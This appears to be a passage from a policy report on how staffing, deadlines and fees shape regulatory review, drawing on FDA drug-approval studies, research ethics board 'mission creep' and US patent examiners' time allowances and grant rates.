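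Bardach and Kagan then drew on their interviews to write the reply an official might give. The official argues that the agency covers almost five million workplaces, so its rules have to be simple, and that letting 3,000 inspectors waive rules on the spot would invite bribery and intimidation. He adds that if the system must make mistakes, it should err on the side of safety. Bardach and Kagan thought both men had a point, since a rule can do good overall and still be absurd in a particular lunchroom.

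Accidents lead to new requirements, which do not always fit the accident. Mashaw traced this in American drug law. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a toxic liquid without testing it. Congress responded by requiring companies to get a licence for every new drug, when it could simply have required them to test. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required proof that drugs work, in addition to proof that they are safe. The new requirement would have made no difference in that case, because thalidomide did work and the FDA had already kept it off the American market under the older law.

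Reviewers face no comparable pressure to remove requirements. A pointless rule does not make headlines, and an official who deletes one takes on the blame for the next accident. *The Consequences of Regulatory Accumulation*, from the Mercatus Center, a think tank sceptical of regulation, lists obstacles that earlier American efforts to clear out old rules failed to address. Rules do get removed, but usually when outsiders insist on it. *Going by the Book* mentions that delegates to New York's constitutional convention of 1846 voted to rescind many product regulations and banned the state from setting up the inspection offices again. OpenAI did retire two of its own outdated tests, but it was also the one paying to run them.

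On this account, accidents lead to new requirements whatever the staffing, but the added requirements can still overload an evaluator. For example, an evaluator might have capacity for twelve reviews a year and receive nine. If each accident adds 2% to the work of every review, ten accidents raise its workload from 75% to 91% of capacity, and the simple queue formula puts the average turnaround at fourteen months instead of four. An observer who then saw long lists of requirements and overworked staff might mistake the overwork for the cause of the long lists.

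Slack could even slow the ratchet, because somebody needs time to go through the old requirements and argue for dropping some.

### Asking is cheaper than judging

Mashaw's essay also contains the clearest statement of the overload explanation. An agency's cheapest way to learn something is to make someone else supply the information at their own expense, so it requests a lot. This explains why overload would lead to more requests if judging a file takes days and asking for another document takes an hour, because a busy reviewer can then gain time and protection with very little work.

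Suppose a reviewer has 20 working days a month and receives ten new files each month, each needing three days. In the first month the reviewer judges six and sends the other four back with a request for one more document. When those four return the next month, the extra reading means each takes three and a half days, or 14 days in total. The remaining six days are enough for two of the ten new files, so the other eight go back with requests. The share of new files that attract a request has risen from 40% to 80% in a month, although nobody has discovered a new risk. Requests will keep growing until someone adds staff, relaxes the standard or stops reading the extra documents.

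After 1962, the FDA raised its demands while it was overstretched. Congress had told it to make sure drugs worked, and manufacturers had between 100,000 and 250,000 products on the market. The law entitled a manufacturer to a formal hearing before the agency refused a drug, but the agency had two hearing examiners, one of whom had spent nearly ten years on the definition of peanut butter.

The agency responded by defining acceptable evidence as essentially a controlled trial in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. Manufacturers without such a trial would not get a hearing. The experience of thousands of doctors who had prescribed a drug for years no longer counted. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the agency on every point.

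Here the staff shortage came before the requirement, which moved work from the agency to the companies, as the overload explanation predicts. But the 1962 law already called for well-controlled studies, so the agency might have set a similar standard even with a hundred examiners. Blinded trials are also much better evidence than doctors' impressions, so a requirement can be worth keeping even if overload produced it.

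If reviewers add requests because they are overloaded, most of those requests should be quick to write, similar from file to file, and time-consuming for the applicant to answer.

### The case for slack

In the spare-time explanation, unused capacity is a temptation. Richard Cyert and James March viewed it more favourably in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They defined organisational slack as the resources an organisation has beyond what it must pay to keep its members co-operating. Slack builds up in good years, and in bad years managers can cut it before they cut anything important. It also funds experiments that nobody would approve if money were tight.

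Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies for *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996). Departments with moderate slack innovated most. Those with very little lacked the resources to experiment, and those with a lot kept weak projects going because nobody had to choose between them. The survey found an association at a single point in time, so it cannot rule out that departments gained slack by innovating.

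An evaluator needs slack for the same reasons. Spare staff would have shortened the gap in UK AISI's testing after the July incident. Reviewers also need time away from the current model to build tests for new dangers, so some growth in scope is a good use of slack. With too much slack, at the far end of Nohria and Gulati's curve, the result is the scope creep that Parkinson's readers would expect, because no one has to choose which questions to keep.

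### Research ethics boards

Committees that approve research on people, called institutional review boards in the United States, have argued about their own growth for decades. Their rules followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The rules originally covered medical institutions with federal grants. According to the University of Illinois, universities gradually applied them to research with or without federal money, to avoid scandals and lawsuits. *Regulating Creativity* (2007), a law review article, describes the spread from medicine to social science and some of the humanities.

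The Illinois White Paper, written by a committee under C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois, called this "mission creep." Gunsalus complained that boards spend too much time on form and too little on substance, and that the process delays research without evidence that it corrects abuses. Researchers sometimes had to submit large amounts of paperwork for routine surveys and interviews. The American Historical Association (2006) stressed that boards that spend their effort on low-risk projects have less left for dangerous research. Widening the scope of review therefore reduces its depth where depth matters most.

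Defenders of the boards can answer that non-medical research also hurts people. In *Tearoom Trade* (1970), the sociologist Laud Humphreys described watching men have sex in public toilets, tracing them through their car number plates, and later interviewing them at home under a false pretext. Exposure could have ruined them. Some harms are also impossible to foresee. In March 2006 six men in a London trial of the drug TGN1412 suffered multiple organ failure, though the trial had been approved. Critics could cite the same case, since investigators found some procedural lapses but none that had affected the outcome, and more paperwork would not have protected the men. Even White, a hostile critic, accepts in *Institutional Review Board mission creep* that someone outside the research team must monitor at least some biomedical studies.

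Nobody in this dispute had good measurements. According to *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*, the white paper recommended gathering more data on what boards do and removing journalism and oral history from their remit. Without counts of requests, staff and caseloads over time, the evidence for the growth is testimony, mostly from the researchers who had to fill in the forms.

That testimony suggests that fear of blame mattered more than staffing. Universities widened the boards' remit to protect themselves, and overload seems to have followed. The boards' history also limits the ratchet theory, because some requirements were eventually removed. Five years after the white paper, Gunsalus said that solutions remained elusive. In 2017 the federal government revised the rules, excluding journalism and oral history and ending yearly re-review for many low-risk studies. The change took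 more than a decade and came from the government, which did not have to face lawsuits against universities.

### Telling the explanations apart

If requirements grow steadily through both hiring rounds and budget cuts, and jump after accidents, the ratchet is enough to explain them. If their growth changes with staffing, the spare-time and overload explanations matter, and the two predict opposite changes. Comparing reviewers in the same office is especially useful where managers assign files at random. Otherwise the most experienced reviewers may get the fewest and hardest files, and ask more questions because the files are harder.

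| What to observe | If spare time drives growth | If overload drives growth |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers rise for an unrelated reason | Requests per review rise | Requests per review fall |
| Applications surge and staffing stays the same | Requests per review fall | Requests per review rise |
| Staff numbers fall | Lists shorten, and few extra flaws get through | Lists lengthen, and more flaws get through |
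| Reviewers in one office have different caseloads | Those with few files ask for more | Those with many files ask for more |
| Who does the added work | Mostly the reviewers, who run extra tests | Mostly the applicant, who supplies documents |
| Wording of the requests | Specific to the product | Much the same from file to file |
| Timing of the requests | Spread out, with more in quiet months | Bunched before a deadline, if a request stops the clock |
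| What happens to the answers | Reviewers read them, but they seldom change a decision | Reviewers leave many of them unread |

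## Drug approval: what user fees and deadlines did to speed and safety

Several decades of drug approvals provide a test of the two explanations. In 1992 the US Congress gave the FDA more reviewers, target dates for its decisions, and new income from fees on the companies whose drugs it reviews. These changes came together, so it is hard to tell which made reviews faster and whether any made drugs less safe.

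### The 1992 bargain

By the late 1980s the FDA took about 2.6 years to review a typical new drug. Critics complained more about the wait than about refusals, and AIDS activists made that complaint hard to ignore. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang attribute the delays partly to the lopsided blame that Mashaw described.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), companies paid a user fee with each new drug application ($573,500 by fiscal year 2004), which the FDA could spend only on reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA promised to act on 90% of applications by a target date. The target was six months for priority drugs, which look like a significant advance on existing treatments, and twelve months, later reduced to ten, for standard drugs.

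Acting on an application means finishing the review and sending the company either an approval or a letter listing what is wrong. A refusal therefore meets the target as well as an approval does. The consequences of missing a deadline are mild. A late drug is neither approved nor rejected automatically, and KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet the date. The FDA met its dates at very high rates for more than a decade, then began missing them more often around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*.

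The FDA is under pressure to meet its deadlines because the act expires every five years, and the fees stop unless Congress renews it. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that a poor record could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars for staff. They also noted that the FDA has less reason to hurry with an application once its deadline has passed, because a late application can no longer count towards the 90% target.

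By law, the fees supplement the FDA's ordinary budget and cannot replace it. The agency sets each year's rates by comparing the resources it needs with the number of applications it expects, as RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains. In fiscal year 2006, fees supplied $220 million, or 42.5%, of the drug centre's $518 million budget, according to the National Academies.

### Review times and staff numbers

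Reviews got faster, though the size of the change depends on which drugs a researcher counts. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) puts the average review at 24.2 months in 1992 and 14.2 months in 2002. PharmaTimes' *Safety fears over faster US drug approvals* reports a steeper fall, from 34 months to 16. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the current median approval time at 12 months for a standard drug and 8 for a priority one. For most wholly new drugs, the FDA's review targets of ten months (standard) and six months (priority) now run from 60 days after submission, once the agency has checked that the application is complete. The targets therefore fall 12 and 8 months after submission, matching the medians.

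The act may not be the only reason reviews became faster. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and compared review times with the FDA's staffing and with features of each company. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

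The timing supports this. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reports that the review staff had been growing rapidly for about five years before the act took effect, because Congress had raised the FDA's budget. During that period, there were no user fees and no review deadlines tied to funding. Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior authors, concluded that a government wanting faster reviews should hire more people, and could pay them from other sources if it worried about industry influence.

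According to Grabowski and Wang, Berndt and colleagues credited the act with about two-thirds of the ten-month fall in review times, or nearly seven months. That estimate covers the act's overall effect, including the staff that the fees paid for. It is compatible with the 2003 study, which tested whether money from companies speeds up reviews more than the same amount of public money, and found little sign that it does.

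The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred employees can't hold at every size of agency. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At that rate, the growth would have cut reviews by 45 months, longer than the average review ever took in these studies. Many of the centre's employees do not review new drugs, but the effect of each new reviewer must also shrink as the staff grows. Staff numbers rose almost every year, as did other things that could have shortened reviews, such as political pressure for AIDS drugs. In *Commands and Estimates*, a technical note on the study, Carpenter mentions that he was still working on models in which companies respond to the FDA by submitting more drugs.

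With those cautions, the drug record is evidence against the simplest version of Parkinson's story, in which extra officials only make work for each other. Decisions came sooner after the FDA hired more people, even before it had deadlines to meet. The record is weaker evidence on whether requirements grew, because a larger staff can read a longer file in less time.

### Approvals bunch before the date

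More staff should shorten reviews of every length. A target date should also produce a cluster of decisions just before it. In a 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues looked for such a cluster among 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved that month, allowing for staff numbers and for the largest companies.

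A pending priority drug was about 17 times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the priority deadline falls, as a drug at the same stage before the act. The ratio was about two in the fourth month and about one and a half in the eighth. Standard drugs are more informative because their deadline moved.

| Approval rate of pending standard drugs, relative to the years before the act | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
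|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month deadline (drugs submitted 1993 to 1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| 10-month deadline (drugs submitted later) | 7.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The cluster moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which a gradual rise in staffing cannot explain. The figures outside the deadline months are imprecise, and the drop after the ten-month deadline was too small to rule out chance.

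The bunching of decisions at the deadline does harm if reviewers cut their work short to meet it, but not if they are only finishing their paperwork on the last day.

### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn first linked the bunching of approvals before deadlines to safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the result in the same journal, which also published a correction to the paper. According to Psychiatric Times, the three argued that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk.

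Carpenter's 2012 paper repeated the test on 337 new drugs from 1993 onwards. It controlled for the disease each drug treats, how many earlier drugs treated it, priority status, the year, and the company's experience with the FDA. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious caution on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

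Withdrawals are rare, so these numbers are rough, and the direction of the difference is much better established than its size. The standard errors imply that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings and from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Carpenter and his co-authors suspected that the damage happens in the final weeks, when reviewers settle the wording of the label and may consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before the deadlines existed. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff described a rush to finish labels at the end of reviews. A rushed reviewer might approve the right drug at the wrong dose, or leave a dangerous drug interaction off the label.

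Part of the gap may arise because drugs approved "at other times" include many that missed approval in the first round and came back with more data. If those drugs turned out safer, the extra data may be the reason, and deadline approvals may be no worse than ordinary first-round approvals. The paper also matched drugs on disease, year and priority status, but this does not fully remove the problem.

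FDA economists continued to object. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 paper in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 new drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. They found no link between review time windows and later boxed warnings or withdrawals, and concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

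If that is right, the later problems were not false clearances. But the sample contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

A 2017 study by outside researchers covered more events because it also counted the FDA's safety communications. Nicholas Downing and his co-authors followed 222 new treatments for a median of 11.7 years and recorded 123 safety events affecting 71 of them. Treatments approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many events as others, with a range of 1.19 to 3.05, as reproduced in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*. Treatments reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer events than the rest, so it is hard to attribute the extra events to speed alone. The deadline effect is probably closer to this near-doubling than to the sevenfold odds of withdrawal in the 2012 paper.

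### Christmas, month-ends and busy Decembers

Regulators also rush when no law sets a date. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

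The FDA's financial year ends in September, so an official quota would have produced a surge then, not in December. Companies don't seem to have caused the December surge either, since drugs they submitted early enough to fall due that month on the normal timetable had no more side effects than others. Cohen and his co-authors think the surge happens because reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

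Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs approved in other months, in both the United States and Europe. The American estimate, which compares drugs for the same disease in the same year, only just passes a weak statistical test. The European estimate is statistically stronger. Widely used drugs get more reports, but the American result held after adjusting for each drug's market size.

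Cohen and his co-authors found that in years when regulators left a larger share of approvals to December, the drugs approved that month had more adverse-effect reports each. In the United States, a share nine percentage points higher was associated with about 10% more reports per drug, and the European figure was similar. The queueing models predict this pattern when the finishing date is fixed. The researchers could not observe when regulators rejected drugs, so they couldn't tell whether the December approvals reflected a real backlog or a wish to improve a poor year's total.

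Cohen and his co-authors also roughly estimated the extra deaths linked to December approvals. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug collects about 1,200 reports of suspected harm. A 20% increase adds about 18,500 reports, and about 7.6% of reports in the American data involve a death. This gives about 1,400 deaths a year, or up to 9,000 under other assumptions. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because a report shows only that someone suspected the drug, and doctors fail to report many real cases. They add that if regulators are normally too cautious, hasty December approvals might do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

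They propose either capping a month's approvals at twice the monthly average of the previous eleven months or holding drugs approved during a rush for a final check in January. Either remedy would delay a drug by a few weeks and need no extra staff.

### Does a faster review mean more side effects?

Deadline studies compare drugs approved at different points on the clock. Other researchers have asked whether shorter reviews are riskier in general.

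Economist Mary Olson studied 310 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund her work. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions to these drugs within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths. A ten-month shorter review was associated with 12% more reported serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths. For the average drug, that is about 37 more reports, including six deaths. After Olson accounted for review speed, whether a drug had gone through the user-fee system made little difference to the number of reports.

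Grabowski and Wang used a similar method and many of the same drugs but reached the opposite conclusion. For drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, they found no association between review time and the number of serious reactions reported in the launch year and the two years after. They did find more reactions to novel drugs and to drugs that had spent less time on sale abroad before reaching American patients.

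The second finding may explain much of the disagreement. Before 1992, most new drugs went on sale in Europe first, and the FDA could watch what happened there, but faster American reviews ended that. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, about 70% of new medicines once reached patients abroad first, and about 70% now win approval first in the United States. Grabowski and Wang held time on sale abroad constant. If fast reviews raise risk partly by making Americans the first users, doing so removes part of the effect they were looking for. Their result can still be correct for the narrower question of whether FDA reviewers miss more when they work faster.

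Grabowski and Wang model a drug's risk as rising when review time falls. Deadlines shorten reviews and so raise risk, while extra staff lower the risk at any given review time. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act set deadlines and funded more staff, so in theory it could have raised or lowered the average drug's risk.

Comparing all the drugs approved before and after 1992 doesn't settle the question of safety either. Berndt and his co-authors found that the share of drugs withdrawn stayed the same. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings. A later study in *Health Affairs*, reported by PharmaTimes, found that drugs approved since 1992 had a one in three chance of a boxed warning or a safety withdrawal within 25 years, which the doctor Sydney Wolfe read as an increase. Trials, drugs and ways of detecting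 harm all changed over those years, and each affects the number of warnings. That number also depends on how willing the FDA is to issue warnings, so it can rise because the agency has become more alert, even if its reviews are no less careful.

The before-and-after comparisons measure the effect of the whole act and cannot separate its parts. Olson, and Grabowski and Wang, estimate the effect of speed, but their results depend heavily on what they hold constant. Only the deadline studies isolate the effect of the deadline. Their evidence is the most convincing, because two independent teams found harm linked to approvals near deadlines and a third found harm linked to approvals before holidays. None of these studies measured what would have happened to the same drug with another month of review.

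### Industry money and independence

Critics of the act worry most that the FDA might go easy on the companies that fund it, a risk that would exist even without deadlines. Wolfe set out the case in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (2014).

Direct evidence of favouritism is thin. Companies pay the application fee whatever the FDA decides. The 2003 staffing study found that the source of the money mattered little for speed, and Olson found that it mattered little for side effects beyond its effect on speed. Larger companies do get faster approvals, but Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) attributed this mainly to the FDA's familiarity with frequent applicants, as in Carpenter's model, and to its preference for the first drugs to treat a disease. Their paper, *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested several explanations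 on 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000.

User fees have a clearer effect on which jobs the FDA does well than on bias in its decisions about particular drugs. The fees paid for many new-drug reviewers, and a committee of the National Academies found that this growth had gone mainly into shortening reviews and related work, such as meeting with companies and giving them guidance. The committee worried that limited resources would slow the detection of risks in drugs already on sale. Congress had originally reserved the fees for new-drug reviews, and companies had little reason to ask for better detection of problems with their own products.

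Every five years, when the fee programme is renewed, the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry that pays the fees. *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a client note from the American law firm Akin, describes more than a year of talks for the latest round. Patient groups and others take part through consultations. The FDA would lose reviewers if the talks failed, so it is in a weak position to refuse a faster timetable. Industry money can therefore influence the FDA even if no reviewer favours a company.

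### What the faster reviews were worth

In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated the overall benefits and harms of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Getting drugs to market sooner lets companies sell more under patent and lets patients benefit earlier, and they valued these gains together at up to about $31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, that equals up to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the first two versions of the act and later withdrew for safety reasons. Attributing the deaths from these drugs to the act gave an upper limit of about 56,000 life-years lost.

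On these figures, the act was well worth having. But the life-years gained were converted from a sum of money, not counted from patients who lived longer, so a drug that sells well adds to the total whether or not it extends anyone's life.

The upper limit on harm also omits most drugs with serious side effects, because it counts only drugs that companies withdrew and most stay on sale with a new warning. Olson's 11% would add about 2,000 reported deaths across her sample. If doctors report one death in ten, and each victim lost ten years of life, the loss is nearly 200,000 life-years. Both assumptions are guesses, and some of the reported deaths had other causes. The benefits of the act could therefore be much larger than the harm or fairly close to it, depending on the reporting rate, which is not well known.

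The estimate of the act's effect also includes gains in review speed that might have been possible without user fees. If the 2003 study is right, Congress could have achieved most of those gains by using tax money to pay for the same reviewers.

### What happened to requirements

None of these researchers counted how many requests reviewers sent per application as staffing changed, which would be needed to test the two explanations. There is some indirect evidence.

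Grabowski and Wang note that the average number of patients in the trials behind an approved drug has risen considerably since the early 1990s, a period when the FDA was also hiring. Reviewers with more time may have asked for bigger trials, as the spare-time explanation predicts. Companies may also have chosen to run bigger trials to compete with rival drugs or to detect a smaller benefit. Reviews still got shorter, so the larger trials did not create a backlog.

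Some study requirements moved from before approval to after it. Under a programme that began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness on early signs that it works and then require further trials. A 2007 law that renewed the fees gave the agency broader powers to demand studies of drugs already on sale. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA attached at least one required or agreed new clinical study to 73 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012. A study after approval adds scope without delaying the launch, and it can find rare side effects that a trial of a few thousand people would miss. It also lets a reviewer who is short of time postpone a hard question. The figures can't show which reason was more common.

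The companies' complaints fit the overload explanation better. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the FDA sends too many letters refusing drugs it later approves. Such a letter counts as acting on time, so a reviewer who is running out of days can meet the target by sending one. The 2012 paper points out that rejections just before a deadline carry little risk for the agency's reputation. But the Chamber is an interested party, and it names factory problems as a leading cause of these letters. Even a reviewer with plenty of time should refuse a drug whose factory fails inspection.

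The FDA's list of duties has grown at each renewal. The first act mainly set deadlines for decisions. The proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032 cover six areas. According to the Chamber, they include a meeting with the FDA about manufacturing three to six months before a company applies, another after the factory inspection, priority for reviewing the plans of major trials, and comments on the label one or two months before the target date. Each commitment addresses a real complaint, and the last should relieve some of the end-of-review rush that worried Carpenter. But all of them use reviewers' hours, and the companies requesting them have little reason to drop old ones. The requirements accumulate like those in the ratchet Bardach and Kagan described, except that here they fall on the reviewer.

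### The 2025 staff cuts and the 2027 renewal

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but spare drug reviewers. This protected the number of reviewers more than the FDA's capacity, because reviewers rely on people who arrange meetings, maintain computer systems and write policy. Work slows if reviewers have to do those jobs themselves.

The effect on review times is hard to see so far. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported median review times of 12 and 8 months, which show no obvious slowdown, but a median can stay on the target date while more drugs miss it by a long way. If reviewers met the dates by working less thoroughly, review times would not reveal it. In Downing's sample, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, so any loss of depth in 2025 would start to show around 2029.

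The current act expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees if Congress doesn't renew it by then. The FDA published the proposed terms of the replacement in August 2026, held a public meeting in September, and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin. An FDA official said in November that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

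Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the new user-fee agreement as shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring, for the first time in thirty years. Earlier renewals added staff along with new commitments. This one adds meetings and early comments but provides for fewer hires, and it keeps the target dates. Unless the FDA drops some of its older duties or finds quicker ways to work, staff will have to take time from reviews to do the new work.

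## What patent examiners and hospital doctors do when time is short

The drug studies compare groups of drugs or whole agencies, so we can learn little from them about what one reviewer does with less time. Patent offices and hospitals handle huge numbers of similar cases and record who decided each one. The US Patent Office also makes it unusually easy to isolate the effect of time, because its examiners get fewer hours to do the same job after every promotion.

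### How the patent office sets examiners' hours

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. The patent office should refuse a patent if the invention is already known or would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. The examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writes to the applicant with any reasons for refusal, and considers the reply. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, spread over several years.

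The patent office sets the hours allowed per application by technical field and pay grade, and managers check every two weeks whether examiners are meeting their quotas. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10% to 15%. The allowances have barely changed since 1976, apart from two extra hours per application in 2010. One junior examiner described the work as "essentially fighting for my life" in a review the office commissioned that year.

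The law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who cannot state a proper reason for refusal in the time available has to grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no written justification. Examiners with less time should therefore be more likely to approve an application.

### Less time, more approvals

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tested this prediction in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, following about 9,000 examiners through 1.16 million applications. They compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the result could not come from lenient examiners being promoted faster. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners, so senior examiners were not simply getting better inventions.

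| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 points |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 points |

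The office granted 68% of applications in the sample, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. Allowing separately for years of experience reduces the rise to 10.3 points.

As examiners were promoted from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of their refusals based on obviousness fell by about five percentage points. These refusals take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. Promoted examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they searched less.

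To check whether the additional patents were weaker, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7. That gap is an average over all GS-14 grants, and on the study's figures the same examiner would have refused roughly a quarter of them at GS-7. If that share also holds for inventions filed abroad, these additional patents would succeed at both offices about 27 points less often than the rest.

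Lighter supervision could explain some of the pattern, since examiners gain the right to sign off their own work at the last two promotions. But the grant rate also rose at earlier promotions, which formally changed only hours and pay. The rate then fell gradually while examiners stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, it was more than five percentage points below where it had started, even though examiners had received further pay rises. The most likely explanation is that examiners gradually learn to build a refusal in the time they have, and each promotion sets them back by cutting that time.

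So far, the patent evidence fits the queueing models, in which pressure makes reviews shallower, and not the idea that overloaded reviewers ask for more. In 2017 Frakes and Wasserman doubted that examiners would save time by sending weak refusals, since the applicant would reply and the examiner would have to deal with the file again. Their later data complicate this. In their slides for a 2019 article, GS-14 examiners sent 0.56 more official letters per application than GS-7 examiners did, among applications with fewer than three letters.

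Of the patent findings, that one comes closest to fitting the overload explanation, because examiners with half the time went through more rounds of letters with the applicant. Some of the extra letters may come from the extra grants, because an application that ends in a patent may go through one more exchange than one the inventor abandons after the first refusal.

### Fees that reward approval

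Drug companies pay the FDA's application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. The Patent Office is also funded by fees, but it collects many of them only if it grants the patent. *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley 2001) lists the renewal fees at the time as $830 after three and a half years, $1,900 after seven and a half, and $2,910 after eleven and a half. An applicant who receives a "final" refusal can file again any number of times, so refusing a persistent applicant brings the office more work and no renewal fees.

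Frakes and Wasserman argued in a 2013 article that these two features push the office to allow more patents when it is short of money. In *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (2014), they found that the office responded to shortfalls by favouring some technologies with higher grant rates or shorter waits. Wasserman told a Senate committee that the office often faces shortfalls, high staff turnover and a large backlog.

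For the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, the two proposed raising examination fees, dropping the fee for issuing a patent, and limiting repeat applications. With the first two changes, the office would collect the money before deciding whether to grant a patent. Comparing the patent research with the FDA's record suggests that a reviewer can take money from applicants fairly safely if the amount does not depend on the decision. The size of an agency's budget still matters, because an underfunded agency has the most to gain from fees that depend on what it decides.

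### Lemley's case for light review

Lemley accepted that the patent office grants many bad patents, but argued that stopping most of them would be wasteful because owners rarely use their patents against anyone. Of roughly two million patents in force, about 2,000 a year led to lawsuits and about 125 went to trial. He estimated that at most 2% of patents are ever litigated, and that about 5% are either litigated or licensed for money. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying renewal fees.

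Lawyers and experts in a lawsuit may spend hundreds or thousands of hours on a patent that the examiner studied for 18 hours. They know which patent matters, and the patent owner's opponent pays them to find its flaws. When courts rule on validity, they find the patent invalid 46% of the time. One view is that the patent office is "rationally ignorant," meaning that finding out the truth about every patent would cost more than it is worth.

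Lemley had to guess the effects of doubling examiners' time. He assumed it would cut both the number of patents and the cost of litigation by 10%, and double what applicants pay their lawyers. He put litigation costs at $2.1 billion a year, so the saving would be about $210 million. Applicants were spending some $4.3 billion a year on getting patents, much of it on lawyers, so doubling their legal fees would cost far more than that.

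Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced earlier guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications. They estimated that doubling examiners' hours would lead to 27% fewer patents and 44% lower litigation costs. It would cost the office $660 million a year and save $904 million in legal costs. Examiners decide 430,000 applications a year, so the extra time would cost about $1,540 per application. It would save about $1,140 in lawsuits, $260 in challenges before the office's own tribunal, and $700 in lawyers' fees from fewer rounds of examination.

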